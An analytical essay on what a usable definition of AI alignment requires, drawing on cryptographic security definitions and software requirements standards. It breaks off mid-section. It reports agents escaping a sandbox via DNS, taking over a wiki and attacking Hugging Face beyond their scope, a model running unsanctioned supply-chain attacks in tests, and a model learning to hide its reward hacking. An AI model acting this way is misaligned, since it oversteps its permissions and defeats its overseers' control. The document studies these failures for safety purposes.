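# Minimal requirements for a usable definition of AI alignment

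## What "AI alignment" has been taken to mean

AI alignment is the field of research concerned with getting artificial intelligence systems to do what people want, or to have the goals people want them to have. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces this concern back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. According to *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), the phrase "AI alignment" came into use around 2016 among researchers thinking about very capable systems that did not yet exist. Other academics and companies adopted it over the following years and applied it to their own problems. The phrase now covers work on chatbots that get facts wrong, recommender systems that polarise their users, and future machines that might seize power.

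This looseness causes practical problems. The EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent, and Jha and colleagues point out that the Act's discussion of auditing does not separate the different senses of "alignment". Testing a model for demographic bias and testing whether it can copy itself onto other computers take different methods, yet both could be called alignment audits. Nobody has a definition that settles every case, so researchers work with incomplete ones. The practical question is what an incomplete definition needs to be usable.

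Alignment is a relation between two things, so Jha and colleagues hold that any definition has to say what is aligned and what it is aligned to. We can call the first the object and the second the target. The object might be a model's behaviour, its goals, a whole deployed product or a group of systems working together. For the target, Großmann cites a list by the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values.

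A user's instructions, intentions and interests can differ. If she tells a coding assistant to get rid of the failing tests, it could follow her instruction by deleting them. But she intended to get working software, and her interests might be best served by not releasing the product at all. It also matters whose instructions or values count, since a developer, a user and the wider public may want different things from the same system.

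The target also has to be fixed beforehand. Großmann argues that nobody can observe an intention directly, so after a bad outcome it is easy to reconstruct one that the outcome violated, and almost any harm can then be called "unintended". He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system would have looked aligned given the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later did severe damage to society, someone judging only by consequences could relabel the system as misaligned, although nothing about it had changed.

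### Four definitions and a working one

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific name "intent alignment" for this.

Christiano's model is a human assistant who is doing their best. The assistant might misread an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it and not realise that H would mind. They might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. None of this makes them unaligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, when H prefers oranges, Christiano still counts A as aligned, because A's goal was to get "whatever H wants" and it was mistaken about what that was. An aligned system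 would also consider whether the choice of fruit matters enough to interrupt H with a question, and it could misjudge this and still be aligned.

Christiano chose the narrow reading deliberately because he thought broader ones include subproblems that are much less urgent and probably need quite different techniques. "Aligned" in his sense does not mean "safe", since a well-meaning system could still do great damage by mistake. He seems to have been comfortable with that. In a 2019 talk, posted as *AI alignment landscape*, he described intent alignment as one part of the larger job of making AI go well.

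Jha and colleagues describe three other concepts that they find in the machine learning literature.

Under task reliability, an AI system is aligned if it does what people want it to do, and misaligned to the extent that its outputs are worse in any respect than the most competent possible outputs. OpenAI's researchers used the word in roughly this way in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. They wrote that language models were not aligned with their users because the models' outputs could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. On this definition, alignment is a matter of degree, and ordinary errors count against it.

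Under social judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the contexts where people deploy it, create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. A recommender system that maximises clicks, exactly as its designers wished, can still be misaligned in this sense by making people addicted or polarised. Because the remedies differ, Jha and colleagues distinguish failures caused by biased or unrepresentative training data from those caused by powerful or malicious people who use a system for their own ends.

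Takeover avoidance comes from the older line of research on very advanced systems. It defines a system as misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". The fear behind this definition is that a system more capable than its overseers could have goals they would reject, and could hide those goals until nobody can stop it. The definition is much broader than its name suggests, because it doesn't mention takeover and would count even a modest program as misaligned if it optimised for some minor undesirable result. It also differs from Christiano's definition when the operator is the problem. A system sincerely trying to help its operator seize power has intent alignment, but can't reasonably be said to avoid takeover.

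A fifth wording, the plainest, comes from the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda produced by a conference of more than a hundred participants from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society. It starts from a common definition on which an AI's goals, values and behaviours should all match what its creators or operators intend. It then notes that scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice much current research works with only the behavioural part, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps both the wording and the reason for it unchanged.

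The contributors set goals aside because of the limits on what researchers can measure, and they do not claim that goals are unimportant. Elsewhere in the 2025 text, they cite findings that systems can behave in line with consistent and sometimes harmful "values". Setting goals aside still leaves a gap, because they report in the 2026 edition that some leading models can recognise a test and behave differently because of it, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to use. The short wording also does not specify whose intentions are meant.

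The table compares the five. Jha and colleagues specify the object and target for their three concepts, but the last column is an inference from how each concept is worded.

| Definition | Object | Target | Is an honest mistake misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | The system's motives | What the operator wants | No |
| Task reliability | Locally measurable behaviour | The developer's intentions | Yes |
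| Social judiciousness | Deployed systems in realistic settings | Some external moral or social standard | Only if it feeds a harmful trend |
| Takeover avoidance | What very advanced systems optimise for | Aims that do not involve takeover | No |
| "Behaves as intended" | Behaviour | Intentions, holder unstated | Yes |

### One change, two verdicts

Jha and colleagues argue that it matters a good deal which of these definitions a researcher picks, because the same change to a system can be progress under one and a setback under another.

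Their main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent falsehoods. Training a model to hallucinate less is an improvement under task reliability, and probably under social judiciousness too, since the model will repeat less misinformation from its training data. But a researcher worried about takeover may object because the model has become more competent. A model with a better grasp of the facts may also have a better grasp of its own situation, including that people are testing it. A model with bad aims could use this to scheme against its overseers or deliberately underperform on an evaluation. The researcher may therefore consider fewer hallucinations undesirable without specific countermeasures.

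The disagreement comes from different threat models, or assumptions about what can go wrong and what would cause it. One camp is concerned about systems that perform their tasks badly, while the other is concerned about systems that competently pursue the wrong task.

The example relies on several steps between fewer false statements and better scheming, and Jha and colleagues have not measured any of them. They list the size of the effect as a question for future experiments. A second case in their paper has more evidence behind it. Developers can train a model so that its written reasoning no longer looks objectionable. This is an improvement if the standard is the model's output, but the training may teach the model to hide its intent. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a similar case, in which a model exploited flaws in the scoring of its programming work and wrote "let's hack" as it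 did so. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them.

One objection is that the different ideals mostly agree in practice. Jha and colleagues partly accept this, noting that filtering harmful material out of training data, for instance, may serve both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance with little loss of performance. They reply that even shared projects can go wrong, as when officials commission tests for self-replication while their real concern is demographic bias. That example shows people wasting effort on the wrong test, but it doesn't show one goal damaging another. They also conclude that no single ideal could unify the three, which seems too hasty. Speed and fuel economy conflict in car design, yet both are part of what makes a car good, and a broad notion of alignment could also have conflicting parts. Someone writing a definition doesn't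 need to settle that dispute, because as long as the ideals sometimes give different verdicts, a claim that some method "improves alignment" has no clear meaning until its author names the object and the target.

### Complete specifications, partial definitions and proxies

A complete specification of alignment would settle which behaviour is acceptable in every situation a system could meet. AI developers now publish documents they call specifications or constitutions, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes this as an emerging best practice. According to the paper, the boundaries remain hard to draw because the same laboratory protocol can serve a harmless biology experiment or a dangerous one, and because a person with a harmful project can break it into steps that each look innocent. People also disagree about how AI systems should behave,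 which the paper describes as a problem that voting and similar procedures can manage but not solve. Großmann goes further and argues that alignment is not well defined at all.

Researchers instead have partial definitions, which settle enough cases to guide research without capturing everything that people mean by alignment. Christiano acknowledged that his was one, calling it "extremely imprecise" and hoping that it would turn out to correspond to some sharper concept, which might only become visible after much more progress. He was unsure what "trying" means for a machine. He rejected the shortcut of equating a system's motives with the objective that its developers trained it on. By analogy, evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that humans are motivated to maximise it. He found "what H wants" even more problematic. The definition is still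 useful, because it settles the apples case and distinguishes alignment from improving a model's general knowledge.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the target, which people use in training or testing because they cannot measure the target itself. In an example from the *Singapore Consensus*, a developer who wants a chatbot to be helpful trains it to earn high user ratings, and the model may learn to pander to each user's opinions. The general pattern, usually called Goodhart's law, is that optimising hard for a measure can break its connection to the thing it measured. Großmann cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation of a proxy first raised and then lowered performance on the standard that the researchers cared about.

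A partial definition has gaps that a careful reader can often see, whereas a proxy gives a number for every case, including those where the number is misleading. Jha and colleagues therefore advise researchers to give proxies their own names. For example, researchers who study takeover have no superhuman systems to experiment on, so they examine something like preferences in current models. Calling this "preference alignment" lets others ask separately whether the result is sound and whether it bears on takeover.

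Some writers include the mismatch between proxy and target in the definition. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, borrows the economic model of a principal who relies on an agent, and holds that misalignment arises whenever someone has misspecified the system's objectives or the principal and agent have unequal information. The second condition is very broad, since a person and an AI system will hardly ever have the same information. Proxies also raise two questions about training. The question of outer alignment is whether a system that did perfectly on the training objective would be aligned, and the question of inner alignment is whether training produces a system that pursues that objective at all.

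Partial definitions vary a great deal in quality. Someone who has to write or judge one can put it through ten tests, roughly in this order:

1. A reader can find its parts in the text: the object, the target, the threat model, and the tolerance, meaning the largest rate of failure it allows.
2. Two competent readers would take the wording in the same way.
3. No system can meet it for a trivial reason, such as doing nothing.
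4. At least one possible system could meet it.
5. Some procedure could settle, for systems of the kind in question, whether one of them meets it.
6. A feasible amount of evidence could support the claim that a real system meets it.
7. A determined search finds no plainly misaligned system that meets it and no plainly acceptable one that fails it.
8. Its author can explain whether it still holds when people combine several systems that each meet it, or run one system many times.
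9. It continues to rule out the right things as systems become more capable.
10. People can still apply it to work that human evaluators cannot check unaided.

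## Stating the parts of a definition before testing it

Anyone trying to define alignment can learn from cryptographers, who have worked with partial definitions for more than forty years. They also started with a widely used word, "secure", that had no precise definition. Before 1982, as the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway recalls in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004), someone would devise a scheme for hiding messages, other people would attack it, and the only reason to trust it was that clever people had failed to break it. Then Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali wrote down what an encryption scheme should achieve, devised a scheme, and proved that it met their definition, assuming that a certain computational problem is hard.

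Writing such a definition is harder than it looks. Katz and Lindell's *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* reports the answers students give when asked what secure encryption means. Many first say that no attacker should be able to find the secret key, but a scheme that ignored the key and sent the message unchanged would meet that requirement. If they say instead that no attacker should be able to find the message, a scheme could still reveal 90% of an employment contract, including the salary. If they forbid the attacker to learn any single character, a scheme could still leak whether the salary is above $100,000. Forbidding "meaningful" information doesn't help much, because nobody knows in advance what will be meaningful to whom. Katz and Lindell accept the answer that an attacker should be unable to compute any function of the message from its encrypted form.

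### The chosen-plaintext game

Cryptographers usually make that last answer precise with a game between an attacker, which can be any program, and a referee who runs the encryption scheme. In *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, Rogaway (2012) gives the underlying idea for two people who share a key, which is that the attacker should be unable to tell apart the encryptions of two messages of equal length. One common version of the game uses a hidden coin, which Rogaway also uses for a different cryptographic tool in *An Obsession with Definitions* (2019).

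1. The referee picks a secret key at random and flips a coin, b, which comes up 0 or 1. The attacker sees neither.
2. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, M₀ and M₁. The referee encrypts M₀ if the coin was 0 and M₁ if it was 1, and returns the result, called the ciphertext.
3. The attacker repeats this as often as its time allows, and can choose each new pair in the light of the ciphertexts it already has. The original message is the "plaintext", hence the name "chosen-plaintext attack".
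4. The attacker outputs a guess, b′, and wins if b′ = b.

An attacker that guesses blindly wins half the time, so cryptographers rescale the result:

advantage = 2 × Pr[b′ = b] − 1

Blind guessing scores 0 and certainty scores 1. An attacker that is right three times in four scores 0.5.

The salary leak now counts as a break, because the attacker can submit two copies of a contract that differ only in the salary, $095,000 in one and $105,000 in the other, and use the leak to work out the coin. The game also exposes a weakness that few people would find by thinking about the word "secure". Suppose a scheme always encrypts the same message to the same ciphertext. The attacker submits the pair (A, A) and then the pair (A, B). If the two ciphertexts match, the coin was 0, and if they differ, it was 1. The attacker is always right, so a secure scheme has to include something that changes with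 each encryption, usually fresh randomness.

The messages must have equal length because longer messages generally produce longer ciphertexts. An attacker who could submit one word and a whole novel would win immediately. Rogaway describes this as a common pattern in definitions, in which the writer allows for whatever is unavoidable and then requires that nothing significant happen beyond it.

There are two ways to define how much advantage is too much. The older, asymptotic approach considers attackers whose running time grows at most polynomially with a security parameter n, such as the length of the key. It requires their advantage to be negligible, meaning that for every power c, the advantage eventually falls below 1/nᶜ as n grows. This separates secure schemes from insecure ones, but it doesn't tell a user whether a particular key is long enough. Rogaway and his colleague Mihir Bellare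 popularised the alternative, concrete security, in which the author states what advantage an attacker with given resources can get, and the user decides whether that is acceptable. Rogaway's examples are 0.9 for an attacker doing well and 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, for one doing poorly. Alignment needs the concrete approach because there is no known setting on an AI system that, like key length, can be increased to drive the failure rate towards zero.

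### Giving the attacker more power

Later definitions kept the basic game but let the attacker do more. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can also have ciphertexts decrypted, except for those the referee has already handed over, because decrypting one of those would reveal the coin. Oded Goldreich's *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) notes that unrestricted attacks of this kind turned out to harm real systems, though people had once considered their effects contrived.

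Under the definition of authenticated encryption, the attacker can also win by producing a new ciphertext that the receiver accepts as genuine. Rogaway thinks this definition didn't arrive until 2000 because nobody had noticed it was missing. People assumed that someone who wanted both secrecy and authenticity would just do both, although some ways of combining them fail.

Many of these schemes rely on a nonce, a number that the sender must never use twice, and the standard definition assumes that the attacker can't repeat one either. But Rogaway writes that programmers reuse nonces "with alarming regularity", and cites the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi security as a recent case. A stronger definition therefore allows the attacker to repeat them. However, a program that meets the stronger definition has to read the entire message before it can output the first bit of ciphertext, so it can't encrypt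 a long stream as it arrives.

In protocols that distribute temporary keys across a network, the attacker can read, alter and delay every message, obtain old keys and take over participants. Bellare and Rogaway's 1995 definition for this setting mistakenly required the attacker's test of a key to be its final move. Charles Rackoff found applications that this left unprotected, and dropping the restriction fixed the problem. Work on universal composability defines security so that it still holds when people build larger protocols out of smaller ones.

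Katz and Lindell reduce all of this to one general form, in which a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". They make assumptions about the attacker's abilities but never about how it will use them, because attempts to predict an attacker's strategy have often failed.

### What a definition is good for without a proof

Katz and Lindell give three principles for modern cryptography. Researchers should begin with a precise definition, state any unproven assumption exactly and keep it as small as possible, and prove that the scheme meets the definition if the assumption holds. Alignment researchers can follow the first two today, but they mostly can't follow the third for large AI models, partly because there are limits on what any general procedure can decide about those models.

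Rogaway insists that definitions have uses besides proofs. They also help people understand each other and find attacks. His best evidence is a scheme for authenticated encryption that the US National Security Agency released in 2001, after reportedly spending a year and a half on it. Rogaway says he broke it quickly, though the time he reports shrank from less than a day in 2004 to "a couple of hours" in his 2012 essay, and to minutes, as he read the specification, by 2019. A second group also broke the scheme right away. Rogaway says he has no particular skill at attacks, but he knew what the definition required and could see that the scheme didn't provide it.

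Katz and Lindell advise researchers to define the goal before they design anything, because researchers who start without a definition tend to stop when they run out of patience and then describe whatever they have built as the goal.

An author who follows this advice doesn't have to find the word's one true meaning. Rogaway argues in his 2012 essay that people construct definitions to serve a community, and could have constructed different ones. In the late 1990s he saw only one reasonable way to define encryption with a shared key. He later preferred another, which includes authenticity from the start and requires the encryption program to take a changing value from outside instead of using randomness. He therefore thinks the best way to judge a definition is to see afterwards how many people use it and whether they do interesting work with it.

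The first half of that measure seems unreliable in fields where everyone copies the leading definition, and Rogaway himself gives a counterexample. A dozen first-round entries in a competition for new encryption schemes claimed to meet a 2012 definition that he considers badly flawed. Many people had adopted the definition without noticing the kind of attack it allowed. An attacker who can put text in front of a secret and have both encrypted may recover the secret in a few requests.

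### The dispute over provable security

Some mathematicians think that cryptographers trust this method too much. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2007) argue that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and frequently leads to confusing and misleading papers. They say there are sometimes convincing informal reasons to reject what a formal proof seems to establish.

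Goldreich's essay is a furious reply to this article, which had appeared online in January 2006. He mainly argues that cryptography deals with adversaries, who do what the designer did not expect. An informal argument relies on the designer's intuition, but what matters is the intuition of the attacker, who moves second. Anyone can describe the damage in vague language after an attack, but the designer has to specify beforehand everything that would count as damage, and vague language is inadequate for that.

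He also denies that proofs are to blame when somebody breaks a "proven" scheme. Researchers built schemes and proved that they met the definitions the students propose, such as the one about hiding the key. When others broke those schemes, the proofs were still correct, but they had established the wrong property.

This answers the first article better than it answers *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011), in which Koblitz and Menezes examine the definitions themselves. They find a surprising amount of uncertainty about which definitions are right, and report that even elegant ones leave out many types of attack. Katz and Lindell describe an attack of this kind. Engineers put schemes with sound proofs onto smart cards, and attackers worked out the keys by measuring fluctuations in the card's power use during encryption. The game used to define security did not let the attacker measure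 power, so the proofs did not cover this attack.

Katz and Lindell respond that with a definition "you at least know where you stand". Engineers could see which assumption had failed, and could either add power measurements to the attacker's abilities or shield the card. Without a definition, it would have been unclear what had gone wrong. I put more weight on this argument than on Goldreich's general case for rigour, but it shows only that definitions make failures easier to diagnose and repair. Koblitz and Menezes are still right that a definition can omit the attack that matters. Such an omission is more worrying for alignment, where people might not get to repair the first serious failure.

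### Five parts of an alignment definition

A definition of alignment has to state five parts. Katz and Lindell's general form includes three of them: a scheme, a break, and an attacker with specified powers. The game adds a fourth, a numerical limit on the attacker's success. Alignment also needs a fifth, an explicit statement of where the claim applies.

| Part | In the chosen-plaintext game | In a definition of alignment |
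|---|---|---|
| Object | An encryption scheme | The behaviour, goals, product or group of systems under judgement |
| Target | The ciphertexts give no help in guessing the coin | What the object must agree with |
| Range of situations | Any pairs of equal-length messages | The tasks, users and surroundings that the claim covers |
| Threat model | Any program with limited time that can request encryptions | What can go wrong, who or what causes it, and with what abilities |
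| Tolerance | The largest acceptable advantage | The largest acceptable rate of failure |

Rogaway recommends that authors say what kind of object they are defining before they say what makes a good one. His example is a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that should look random. A function that takes 100 random bits and always outputs 200 zeros is still a generator, but a bad one, because an attacker can tell its output from random bits almost every time. In the same way, an author should say what counts as an AI agent, and where one run of it begins and ends, before saying which agents are aligned. Otherwise, the author may be tempted to dismiss a failure by deciding that the system wasn't an agent at the time.

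Cryptographers can fill in much of the table with little work because their games have a closed interface. The attacker can make only the requests the rules allow and sees only what the referee returns, so the object has a fixed form. The range of situations needs no separate specification, since the attacker chooses the messages and can search for bad ones. The referee determines whether the attacker won by comparing two bits, which leaves nothing to dispute. Cryptographers still have to decide how much power to give the attacker and how much advantage to tolerate, but they can list every permitted move.

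An AI agent with a web browser and a command line has no such list. A person may have to judge whether an action agrees with an instruction, and two people may judge differently. Many failures also happen when nobody is choosing inputs to provoke them, so a definition of alignment has to state the range of situations separately, whereas in cryptography the threat model can cover it.

People can also believe that an interface is closed when it isn't. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) describes an agent that OpenAI was training in September in an environment meant to have no internet access. The agent got around the restriction through a weakness in DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. As in the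 smart card example, a possible move was missing from the description of the interface, but here the system under test found it. An alignment definition that includes the phrase "in a sealed environment" relies on an engineering assumption, which its author should list.

### Fixing the target before the outcome

The target is the easiest of the five parts to fill in too late. Großmann's first claim is that alignment is not well defined, partly because people can easily relabel a system as misaligned in hindsight, as in his Transformer example. He compares the right approach to negligence law, in which courts judge an action by what people could have known at the time.

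He has other reasons for not inferring misalignment from outcomes. An aligned system can cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. It is also unclear how long to wait before judging. Suppose an AI system helps a drug company improve a protein interaction for a treatment. Years later, a new pathogen turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, and the same work becomes dangerous. If the target was "cause no harm", whether the system was aligned depended on a pathogen that may not have existed when it did the work.

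In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. The company then promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. The framework may be a good one, but OpenAI already knew about this case when writing it, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the case shaped the standard.

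The other incident is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Großmann quotes a message in which one agent noted that exploiting outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then proposed to continue because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were already doing it. The agent had stated the limit before crossing it, so nobody has to reconstruct an intention afterwards.

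Fixing a target early doesn't settle which target to choose. Großmann separates that question from how to find out what people want and what an action will lead to, and from what to do when the target changes. AI systems may cause some of that change by shifting the preferences people later use to judge them. Writing down a target and dating it won't stop this, but it lets people see which version they are applying. Großmann concedes that people can specify a target explicitly for narrow tasks, for instance by restricting an agent to approved actions. His first claim is therefore much stronger against "human values" than against alignment with a short written list.

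Negozio (2025) deliberately leaves "alignment" undefined in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, which proposes that isolated superintelligent systems check one another's alignment. He argues that ordinary use across human discourse fixes the word's meaning, and that formal definitions are brittle and introduce loopholes. He also argues that a superintelligence that had absorbed the whole human record could work out what people mean better than any individual could.

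He is right about the loopholes, as the students' definitions of encryption show. Cryptographers found such loopholes and rewrote the definitions, which they could do only because the definitions were written down. The larger difficulty is that "alignment" has no single ordinary meaning, as shown by the competing concepts Jha and colleagues describe. Negozio's solution is to accept a proof of alignment under any one valid interpretation. It seems to follow that a system could qualify as aligned by being very reliable at its tasks, whatever it planned to do later.

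The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling take a more promising approach in a 2025 article. As Großmann summarises it, they accept that people's values differ and propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. He replies that this only moves the problem, because someone now has to define a fair process. He is right, but people can sometimes agree on a procedure when they can't agree on a result, as when they accept an election their side lost. The proposal is also compatible with fixing the target in advance. Developers can test a system against the principles, but only after the process has produced them and someone has written them down.

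Großmann leans towards McKinlay and colleagues' definition of value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". A developer can't use this definition to decide whether to release a particular agent, though it may be a sensible description of how societies will have to live with AI systems.

### The scope definition, version 1

The rest of the tests need something to work on, and the narrow target that Großmann concedes is a good place to start. It is also a live problem: Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's public release after finding it worse at staying within the limits that users set. Version 1 of the scope definition reads:

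> An agent is aligned on a set of tasks if, in at most 0.1% of runs, it acts outside the permissions written before the run.

The object of the definition is the behaviour of an agent, meaning a particular AI model together with the tools and standing instructions that let it act over many steps. A run starts when the agent receives a task and ends when the agent stops or someone stops it. Unlike in Christiano's intent alignment, motives don't matter, so an honest mistake that takes the agent outside its permissions counts as a failure.

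The **target** is a written list of what the agent may do, and anything not on the list is outside it. A coding agent's list might let it edit the files in one project and run that project's tests. There is recent evidence against using a list of bans instead. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran the earlier GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity scenarios. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* (2026), the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but went ahead anyway because the action was harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Under a list of bans, it would often be true that nobody had forbidden the action. A list of permissions removes that excuse, but it doesn't guarantee obedience. In some tests, the institute had told the model that anything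 not listed as in scope was off limits, and it still attacked simulated targets.

The definition's range of situations is a named set of tasks, such as routine maintenance of one company's software, and it supports no claims about other tasks. Version 1 omits how often each task comes up, which matters because an agent that oversteps only on difficult tasks will have a higher failure rate when more of its tasks are difficult.

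The **threat model** covers an agent that oversteps on its own, without anyone trying to trick it. It excludes malicious users and outsiders who plant instructions in a web page for the agent to find. Following Katz and Lindell's practice with attackers, version 1 assumes nothing about how or why this happens. The agent might misread its permissions, be too eager to finish the job, or have some goal of its own.

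**Tolerance.** A run fails if the agent takes at least one action that its permissions don't cover, and the definition requires

Pr[a run fails] ≤ ε, with ε = 0.001

or one run in a thousand. There is no deep reason for this number. As with concrete security, the person relying on the agent has to decide whether it is low enough, and an agent that does a million runs a year could overstep in a thousand of them and still qualify. For a rough sense of scale, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people depend on, in 29.2% of the institute's simulated runs. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so they don't estimate how often either model would overstep in ordinary use.

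Counting runs in this way treats one stray web request the same as a break-in. That is crude, but Rogaway recommends simple and pessimistic definitions for basic building blocks, even when more complicated ones would be more faithful. However, his defence of the pessimistic standard for ciphers depends partly on existing ciphers seeming to meet it, and it is much less clear that any useful agent meets the standard used here.

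## Checking the wording against software requirements criteria

Version 1 of the scope definition states all five parts, but two people can still read a word in one of them differently. Engineers have the same problem when they write software requirements, which are statements of what a system has to do or what qualities it must have, and they use checklists to catch ambiguous wording. One checklist is in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), an international standard on requirements that is usually called 29148. A definition of alignment becomes a requirement as soon as somebody decides that a product must meet it.

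The standard has separate criteria for a single requirement and for a set of requirements. *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements* (Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues, 2024) summarises nine for a single requirement. The same nine appear in the *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023) from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). *UOOR* (2025) adds "traceable", which means that people can follow a requirement back to its source and forward to its consequences in the product. The table applies the nine to an AI agent that maintains a company's software.

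| Criterion | Meaning | A statement that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Removing it would leave a gap | "The agent may not delete backups", if its permissions already leave out deletion |
| Appropriate | It has the right level of detail and doesn't dictate the design | "The agent runs on a network with 80 layers" |
| Unambiguous | It has only one reading | "The agent respects the user's intent", which could be the intent she stated or the one it infers |
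| Complete | A reader needs no further information to understand it | "The agent asks before taking risks", which omits whom it asks |
| Singular | It covers one thing | "The agent stays within its permissions and reports its mistakes" |
| Feasible | A system could meet it within the project's limits, at acceptable risk | "The agent never makes a mistake" |
| Verifiable | Someone can prove, or ideally measure, that the system meets it | "The agent has good values" |
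| Correct | It accurately states the need behind it | "The agent earns high user ratings", if the need is for sound advice |
| Conforming | It follows an agreed template | "Staying in scope is a priority", if the template begins "The agent shall" |

The standard's criteria for sets include completeness and consistency, according to *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* (2016), which used an earlier edition. INCOSE has six:

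- Complete: the set covers everything necessary without help from another set. Rules for an agent's file edits are incomplete if it can also send email.
- Consistent: the requirements don't conflict or overlap, and each word keeps one meaning. If one rule lets the agent run every test and another bars it from the internet, they conflict as soon as a test downloads data.
- Feasible: one system could meet all of them together. An agent might be able to ask before every change, or to finish within a minute, but probably can't do both.
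- Comprehensible: readers can see what the set requires of the system and how the system fits into the larger one around it. Few operators could follow 4,000 unsorted permissions.
- Able to be validated: someone can show that meeting the requirements would achieve the goals behind them. If the goal is for a company to keep control of its software, there has to be a way to argue from "the agent stays within its permissions" to that goal.
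- Correct: the set accurately represents the needs it came from. Rules that reflect only the security team's concerns misrepresent a company that also needs its software to work.

*System Requirements Definition*, by the systems engineers Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan, distinguishes checking that a requirement is well formed from checking that it is the right requirement. One of its own examples shows why both checks are needed. A coffee maker must have a "warm" setting of 96°C and a "hot" setting of 100°C, each plus or minus 2°C. The wording includes numbers, units and tolerances, but 98°C falls within both ranges, so a manufacturer could meet the requirement with two buttons that do the same thing.

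### Three definitions under audit

The first definition to audit is Christiano's intent alignment, "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The second is "helpful, honest, harmless", a slogan for AI assistants that Anthropic popularised. The third is version 1 of the scope definition, which limits the runs in which an agent "acts outside the permissions written before the run".

An auditor can use INCOSE's rules on wording to flag vague adjectives such as "reasonable", joining words such as "and", and absolutes that no system can achieve, such as "never".

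| Definition | Word that fails | Criterion | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | "trying" | Verifiable | "When H tells A that H's preference has changed, A acts on the new preference in at least 99% of trials" |
| Intent alignment | "wants" | Unambiguous | "what H asked for before the task began" |
| Helpful, honest, harmless | the implied "and" | Singular | Three separate requirements |
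| Helpful, honest, harmless | "helpful" | Complete | "The assistant completes the task that the user states" |
| Helpful, honest, harmless | "honest" | Unambiguous | "The assistant states nothing as fact that it rates as probably false when someone asks it separately" |
| Helpful, honest, harmless | "harmless" | Feasible | "The assistant gives out information from a written list of dangerous topics in at most 0.1% of conversations" |
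| Scope, version 1 | "acts" | Unambiguous | "takes at least one action", with a definition of "action" |
| Scope, version 1 | "permissions" | Unambiguous | The same word, with a definition |
| Scope, version 1 | "written" | Complete | "that its operator wrote" |
| Scope, version 1 | "runs" | Complete | "runs drawn at random from the operator's ordinary work" |

The rewrites of intent alignment are easier to check, but they lose most of what Christiano cared about. In his apples example, the first rewrite would test whether A switches to oranges when H corrects it. A system that only wanted to look obedient would switch too, so it could pass without trying to do what H wants. The second rewrite fails H whenever H asks for the wrong thing. Someone who cares about motives could reasonably keep the word "trying" despite its vagueness and use the rewrites as proxies.

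Once "helpful, honest, harmless" becomes three requirements, the criteria for sets apply, though it's a little unfair to hold a slogan to this standard. The slogan leaves a conflict between "helpful" and "harmless" unresolved. A user may state a task that needs information from the list of dangerous topics, and the assistant then can't meet both requirements. The set needs a further rule, for instance that the list takes priority over the user's task.

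All three definitions also fail the "conforming" criterion. *ReqBrain* (2025) gives two sentence patterns that the standard recommends. The shorter is subject, action, constraint, and the longer is condition, subject, action, object, constraint. Verbs such as "shall" and "may" signal what kind of statement a sentence is. Opening each definition with "The agent shall" would make them conform, but it wouldn't make any of them clearer.

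The most serious fault in version 1 is the passive "written", which leaves out who does the writing. An agent that wrote itself generous permissions a second before starting work would satisfy the definition.

### What counts as an action and a permission

The simplest choice would be to count each command that the agent issues as one action. But a single command can start a script that emails every customer, and if the agent has permission to run scripts, the run would count as a success. Going to the other extreme doesn't work either, because nobody could write permissions for every instruction that a processor executes. Version 2 uses a unit between these:

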